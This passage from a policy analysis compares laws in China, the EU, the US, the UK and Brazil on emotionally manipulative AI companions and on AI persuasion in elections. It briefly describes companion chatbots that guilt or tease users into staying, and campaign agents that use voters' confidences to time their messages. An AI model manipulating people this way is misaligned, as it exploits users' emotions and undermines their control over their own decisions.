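China regulates AI's emotional influence on people most directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, prohibit models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and let people switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. The Cyberspace Administration of China later published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. It issued the final version, the Interim Measures, with other ministries in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

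The Measures prohibit providers from using emotional manipulation to induce people to make unreasonable decisions, and do not require proof of financial loss. The December 2025 draft also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and prohibited emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave. If regulators enforced that last rule, the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps would be illegal in China, even though they kept people for only a minute or so.

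This broad wording gives officials wide discretion, because an "unreasonable decision" could be almost any choice a regulator dislikes. The same rules also require AI companions to respect the state's limits on political content. A law that protects people from a company's power over their choices can give the government similar power, and people in China have few ways to contest how officials use it.

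### Prohibiting the method or the harm

Existing and proposed laws differ most on whether a seller breaks the law just by influencing people in a certain way, or only if the influence harms them.

| Law | Status | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | A manipulative technique, an impaired decision and actual or likely significant harm |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | An unfair practice likely to change a consumer's decision |
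| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate |
| US ban on unfair practices | In force | Actual or likely substantial injury, which can be small for each person |
| UK consumer law | In force | Usually, an unfair practice likely to change a consumer's decision |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force | Emotional manipulation that induces an unreasonable decision |

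Requiring regulators to show harm protects sellers and speakers from rules that nobody can apply predictably, because people often disagree about which messages are manipulative. A charity that shows a hungry child plays on emotion, but few people want such appeals to need a lawyer's approval. Regulators who have to show real damage are also less likely to punish advertising merely because they find it vulgar or think customers chose badly.

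But the requirement excludes most of the influence described in the earlier sections. Sponsored advice costs a shopper a few pounds, a companion's guilt trip takes up a minute, and a well-timed message sells a jacket that the customer can afford. Each of these may still reduce the person's control over a decision. Akbulut and colleagues would call that a process harm, and a law that covers only harmful outcomes provides no remedy for it. Proving harm also takes time, and the client's software may have replaced a sales method by the time a regulator has shown that it damaged people.

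Lists of banned practices are more predictable than a general ban on manipulation, but software that learns from sales can find tactics that aren't listed. For example, if the law bans begging users to stay, an AI companion can instead say that it has one more thing to tell them. In the Jessie experiment, this kept people longer than begging did.

Utah's rule on mental health chatbots suggests a better approach to emotional targeting, because it restricts what information a company may use to target adverts rather than what the chatbot may say. An inspector can check the software and its logs to see whether something a user confided affected the choice of advert, without having to judge whether the advert was manipulative or what the user would otherwise have bought. A similar rule for shops, banks and companion chatbots could prohibit businesses from using signs of distress to decide what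 to sell someone, or how or when to sell it. It would need an exception for people who ask for this kind of help, such as a smoker who wants a message during a craving.

The size of the fine could still depend on the harm done. The shop in Lyon would have to stop using Claire's break-up as soon as an inspector found this in the logs, whether or not she regretted buying the jackets. A lender that used the same method to push people into debt would pay a much larger fine.

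## Laws on political persuasion by AI

Lawmakers can't simply copy a rule about selling to people in distress into election law, because constitutions protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. A taxi firm that used a customer's fear of a dark bus stop to sell her a ride home might break consumer law, but a mayoral candidate who sent her the same message to win her vote would be engaging in political speech.

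### Speakers, listeners and a harm nobody can measure

American courts draw the sharpest line between commercial and political speech. A state may ban misleading product adverts, but it must normally show a compelling reason and prove that no milder measure would work before it can restrict a political message because of its content. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it was false. European judges allow more regulation. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on paid political adverts on television and radio by nine votes to eight.

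A campaign that uses AI software has a right to free speech, though the software itself does not, and voters have a right to hear the campaign. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, not those of the foreign senders. A voter who wants to question a candidate's chatbot has a similar interest in receiving its answers.

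Harm is also harder to define in politics than in commerce. A regulator can at least compare Mara's savings bond with the account she never heard about. To show that a message about a bus stop harmed a voter, an official would have to decide that she should have preferred the other candidate. A governing party could easily abuse that power. An investigator also could not check how she voted, because the ballot is secret.

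Still, election law has long prohibited certain methods without measuring harm. Bribing a voter is illegal even if she would have voted the same way anyway. In 1992 the US Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling station. English law prohibits undue spiritual influence, and in 2015 a court annulled the election of the mayor of Tower Hamlets, in London, partly because more than 100 Muslim clerics had signed a letter that presented voting for him as a religious duty. The case shows that a law can cover psychological pressure, but also that it is contentious for a judge to decide when persuasion becomes unlawful.

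### Does freedom of thought protect voters from manipulation?

Human rights law protects voters' freedom to form opinions as well as campaigns' freedom to speak. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees freedom of thought in Article 18 and the right to hold opinions without interference in Article 19. Governments may limit free expression for some purposes, but not these two rights. In 1996 the UN committee that monitors the treaty wrote that voters should form their opinions free from "manipulative interference of any kind".

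Taken literally, that phrase would cover the message about the dark bus stop, but the committee did not define manipulation, and its comments do not bind courts. Judges also have good reason to interpret the right narrowly. It allows no exceptions, so if every attempt to influence someone interfered with her freedom of thought, governments would have to ban even election posters.

In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested factors for telling the difference, including whether the person consented, whether the persuader concealed anything, how unequal their power was, and whether harm followed. The campaign does badly on the first three, since the voter never agreed to its use of her remark about her mother, did not know why the message came late in the evening, and could not see its instructions. The fourth is difficult to apply because,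 again, harm is hard to measure.

The treaty also binds governments rather than candidates, so a voter would have to argue that the state had failed to protect her. Courts have hardly tested that argument. Freedom of thought is more useful to legislators, as a reason to regulate how campaigns use people's data. American judges have instead used it to restrict the government. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reasoned that the government has no business controlling people's minds, so it may not tell them what to read at home. Limiting how a campaign uses private information addresses both concerns better than limiting which arguments a voter may hear.

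### What the EU treats as a political advert

The main European law on this subject is *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Under it, almost any message by or for a party, candidate or campaign organisation is political advertising, unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" a vote or the making of a law. Both kinds of message must also be something people normally pay for, come from an organisation's own staff, or belong to a contracted campaign. Personal opinions and ordinary journalism do not count unless a third party pays for them.

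Whoever publishes a paid political advert must label it, name the sponsor and any organisation that controls the sponsor, and say which vote it concerns. A longer transparency notice gives the amount spent, where the money came from and, where possible, how many people saw the advert. National authorities can impose fines of up to 6% of a sponsor's or provider's annual income or turnover.

Stricter rules apply when a campaign uses personal data to choose who sees an online advert. The campaign must have collected the data from the person herself, with her explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not profile people using especially sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion or health. It also may not target anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age.

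These rules do not restrict what an advert may say, so a labelled message can be as frightening as the sponsor likes. The European Commission's consultation draft, *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), treats an emotional tone as only one sign that a message is political.

### Testing a campaign chatbot against the Regulation

Suppose the mayoral race takes place in an EU city. The definition covers messages sent "by any means", so the AI's side of a text conversation can be political advertising. The need for a label depends mainly on whether the campaign pays someone else to provide the AI. The preamble exempts text messages and phone calls "provided that no political advertising service is involved". So if a party's own staff build and run a chatbot, its messages need no label under this law, although the AI Act still requires a notice that the voter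 is talking to a machine.

Computer services are exempt when they are purely ancillary, but an ancillary service has no direct influence on an advert's content. A vendor such as Convos would therefore have a weak claim to the exemption, because its system writes the replies. Under the draft guidance, a party that posts an agency's material on its own social media account does not need to label it, because nobody was paid to publish it. By analogy, a party and its vendor might avoid the label if the party paid the vendor to build the agent and then ran it from the party's own account. The vendor would still have to keep records of its work.

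The rules on personal data apply even when the party does everything itself. Answering a voter's question about buses is probably not targeting, since anyone who asks gets an answer. But the party probably is targeting her if, two weeks later, it uses her remark about her mother to choose what message to send her and at what hour. The preamble warns of adverts sent at specific moments to take advantage of people when they are sensitive to a message.

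| Chatbot | Label and transparency notice | Limits on personal data |
|---|---|---|
| A party's own chatbot, which only answers questions | No | Probably not |
| A party's own chatbot, which uses earlier chats to choose whom to text and what to say | No | Yes, if it counts as online |
| A vendor's agent, which writes and sends texts for the party | Probably | Yes, if it uses personal data to target people and counts as online |
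| A companion app paid to praise a candidate | Yes | Yes, if it uses personal data to choose whom to tell |
| A general assistant that nobody has paid | No | No |

The Regulation does not define "online". A WhatsApp message should qualify, but a campaign might argue that an ordinary text message does not, because it travels over the phone network.

Profiling is an even harder question. A voter who explains her doubts about a candidate reveals her political opinions. If the software classifies her as left-leaning and chooses its arguments accordingly, it is probably profiling her unlawfully, even if she consents. IONCandidate, which groups voters by what they have said, would be hard to use legally in the EU. But a strict interpretation of the law could prohibit an AI from responding sensibly to what a voter has just written. In March 2026 regulators were still asking companies how they distinguish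 permitted personalisation from prohibited profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Stakeholder event on EDPB Guidelines on the processing of personal data* (2026).

### The platforms stop selling political adverts

The largest platforms left the market instead of adapting to the Regulation. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024. Meta stopped selling political, electoral and social issue adverts in the EU on 6 October 2025. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties". Pulse-Z reported that the two withdrawals removed about €87 million in annual spending, based on the 2024 European elections.

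Charities and newspapers were affected too. *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* (Calabrese, 2026) describes organisations that could advertise "donate to organisation X" but not "support our work on climate change". Some promoted branded merchandise instead, because platforms allowed it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta's Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reports that Meta's ban also blocked adverts from news organisations.

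Hungary's parliamentary election in spring 2026 was an early test. In January, 14 candidates from the ruling party, Fidesz, placed 181 political adverts on Facebook, and Meta removed only 19 of them, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*. Many such adverts had run under other categories. In *The Houdini Ads*, Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) found political cartoons and deepfakes under labels such as Business, Finance and Autos. Platforms responded to individual reports but missed patterns across accounts, including in AI-based advertising operations, according to Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap*.

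Adverts that platforms do not recognise as political carry no information about spending or targeting. The civil liberties group Liberties found that transparency had declined since the bans, partly because Google had removed its archive of political adverts. By January 2026, Hungary had not named an authority to enforce the law or set any penalties. Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* reports that Cypriot researchers found election adverts still on sale before their country's vote.

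Opinions differ on whether voters are worse off. Journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz consider the shutdown a net benefit despite the deepfakes that got through, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2026). AlgoSoc says a ban can reduce the advantage of parties with more money to spend, but Who Targets Me's *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU* argues that a ban favours people whose posts the algorithms already amplify. Both effects are plausible, and one election isn't enough to show which is larger.

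The withdrawal also gives European campaigns a reason to try AI conversations. A party that can no longer buy adverts on Facebook can still run a chatbot on its own website, where voters would see no transparency notice. There is no good evidence yet that parties have made this switch.

### American states regulate fabricated images

Twenty-eight American states had passed laws on AI in political adverts by March 2026, and most of these laws require disclosure rather than ban anything, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Many of the laws apply only to campaigns and not to people who share the material on social media.

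These laws address material like an advert against James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee used AI to generate a lifelike video of him reading out posts he had written years earlier. Most of the words were his own, but the AI voice added approving comments such as "So true." A small label in the corner read "AI-generated". A deepfake of the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff went further and invented a quotation in which he said he had only seen a farm on Instagram.

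Courts have struck down some of the stricter laws. After Christopher Kohls posted a parody advert with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, California passed two laws in 2024. One banned distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates near an election, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls and others sued, and in August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez ruled that the first law violated the First Amendment and the second conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

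A law that only requires naming the sponsor is more likely to survive a court challenge. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court removed limits on political spending by corporations but upheld, by eight votes to one, rules that make advertisers say who they are. A state could probably require a campaign's chatbot to name the committee that pays for it, if the notice were short enough not to crowd out the message.

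### Why a truthful chatbot escapes these laws

The typical deepfake law applies to a realistic image, recording or video that makes a real person seem to do or say something they didn't. The message about the dark bus stop contains no picture, imitates nobody and makes no false claim, so the campaign could send it to 100,000 voters without breaking such a law.

Lawmakers had good reasons to begin with deepfakes. A fabricated video deceives people about a fact that a court can check, and the person it depicts can sue. A chatbot that makes only true statements can still influence voters through the order of its arguments, what it leaves out and when it sends messages. A general ban on these methods would also threaten speeches and leaflets, which are selective too.

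Deepfake laws would apply to a chatbot that sent a voter a fake recording of the rival candidate. Some might also apply to a chatbot that spoke in a candidate's cloned voice without permission. Deepfake laws would not apply to IONCandidate's use of a candidate's written voice with the candidate's approval.

### Federal rules cover calls better than texts

Reuters found no federal regulation of AI in political messaging, but phone calls are a partial exception. In February 2024, shortly after New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law. Callers, including political campaigns, therefore need people's consent before calling their mobile phones with an AI-generated voice. Political consultants had challenged the law's restrictions on robocalls as a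 violation of free speech, but in 2020 the Supreme Court left the restrictions in place for political calls.

AI agents would therefore need consent to call voters' mobiles. A Republican operative told Axios that such agents would phone voters. The consent requirement is less secure than it was, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that district courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law.

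Text messages have no voice, so the ruling does not cover them. The law restricts texts sent with an automatic dialling system, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns usually text people from a voter list, so the Wisconsin committee could probably have sent its 1.1 million texts under this law without the recipients' consent. It would have needed their consent to call their mobiles and deliver the same message in an AI voice.

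The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in 2024, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate or party applies whatever technology is used. That ban would cover an AI that impersonates a rival candidate, but not one that honestly speaks for the campaign's own candidate.

### Brazil prohibits chatbots from recommending a vote

On 2 March 2026, Brazil's electoral court unanimously approved new rules for that October's general elections, according to *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026). The rules include a ban on new AI-made content that uses a candidate's image or voice, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The court's published resolution extends the ban to unpaid posts and reposts (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2026).

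Since 2024, Brazil has also required campaigns to disclose their use of chatbots and banned those chatbots from simulating a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. *Inteligência artificial e eleições de risco*, a set of training slides from the regional electoral court TRE-MT, quotes the ban, and the 2026 amendments appear to leave it in place. IONCandidate's first-person texts would probably be illegal in Brazil even if they were labeled and the candidate approved them.

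The 2026 rules also prohibit AI providers from ranking, recommending or prioritising candidates, even when a user asks, and from letting their systems express an electoral preference. These bans protect voters from a biased assistant whether or not anyone finds a sponsor, which the European Regulation cannot do. But they also prevent adults from getting answers they have requested.

The Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro's *Boca de IA* (2026) tested compliance by asking seven chatbots questions such as "Who should I vote for?" in March and again in May, after the rules took effect.

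| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The increase in the average comes entirely from Meta AI, which had blocked election questions in March and switched to a new model in April. The average for the other six fell from 77% to 74%. The institute asked each chatbot only about a dozen questions per round, so small changes mean little.

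It also counted any ranking as a violation, whatever the criterion, because courts had not yet interpreted the rule. In one example, Claude declined to name the best candidate but described the leading contenders in the polls. Such an answer can favour candidates who are already ahead, though it is far from telling someone how to vote. The chatbots rarely mentioned candidates with little support.

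The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) has enforced its rules on AI content, in one case unanimously upholding part of an injunction on 14 August 2026. It distinguished political criticism, which expresses a judgement, from a claim that a candidate did something specific, which needs some basis in fact. That distinction helps against false claims but would not stop a truthful chatbot. There is still no evidence that the court has penalised a provider for recommending candidates.

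Brazilian judge Dias Toffoli said that using chatbots or robots to boost campaign material is "totally prohibited", even if the material is true, according to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). Parties and candidates must do the boosting themselves. American courts would be very unlikely to accept such a broad rule for political speech.

### Banning the agent or limiting what it knows

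A legal ban on campaign chatbots would have much the same advantages and drawbacks as OpenAI's ban. It would be simple to apply, but it would also block honest agents, and campaigns could evade it with open models. The Hungarian adverts suggest that some campaigns would disguise their chatbots, for example as surveys. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban?* concludes that banning paid political adverts made them harder to find but did not eliminate them.

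A ban on impersonation is easier to defend. A campaign can make every argument it wants without pretending that its software is a volunteer or the candidate, so the ban takes very little away from speakers or listeners.

Limits on targeting, like Utah's rule on mental health chatbots, would restrict the private information campaigns can use to tailor their arguments, but not the arguments themselves. These limits would probably not make campaigns much less persuasive, because tailoring messages to a few personal facts has added little persuasive effect in most experiments. They would mainly protect people from having what they shared in confidence used against them.

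In the United States, even these limits could fail in court. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records to market drugs to those doctors. But that law singled out marketers, so a privacy rule that covered everyone who collects sensitive information through a chatbot would have a better chance of surviving than one aimed only at candidates.

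### Opening the conversations to scrutiny

A public archive of campaigns' AI conversations with voters would let rivals and journalists answer arguments they otherwise never see. The European Union's rules already provide for a public repository that would keep each online political advert for seven years. That works for a poster or a video that many people see, but if 10,000 voters each received ten replies, the repository would need 100,000 entries. Readers would also need the voters' side of the conversation to make sense of the replies, and this could reveal voters' politics, illnesses and family troubles. Removing names might not be enough to hide their identities in a small town.

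A better archive would contain the system prompt, the documents the agent uses, its opening messages and a record of every change. The campaign could also provide a public copy of the agent, so a journalist could ask it about the cost of the bus line and the rival campaign could correct a mistake before polling day. Opponents would learn something about the campaign's tactics, as they already do from its television adverts. American judges might still resist a compulsory archive, as in 2019, when a federal appeals court blocked a Maryland law that required news websites to publish information about the political adverts they carried.

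The public copy might behave better than the private one, especially if the private one uses data about each voter, so someone has to examine real conversations. Independent researchers could do this in a secure system without publishing what voters said. A random sample of 400 conversations would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share contained an appeal to fear.

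Regulation 2024/900 gives vetted researchers, journalists, election observers and rival politicians a right to request records from companies that provide political advertising services. But these companies have up to a month to reply, which can be too late in an election. National authorities can demand many of the same records within 48 hours during the last month of a campaign. The Regulation does not clearly give anyone a right to full transcripts of chatbot conversations, and a party that runs its own chatbot only has to share information about its targeting.

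Legislators could close these gaps by requiring any campaign that uses an AI agent to keep the agent's logs and give approved researchers a random sample of them each week. Small campaigns could have their vendor do this. The researchers would have to report false claims and the use of private information soon enough for voters to consider the findings before they vote.
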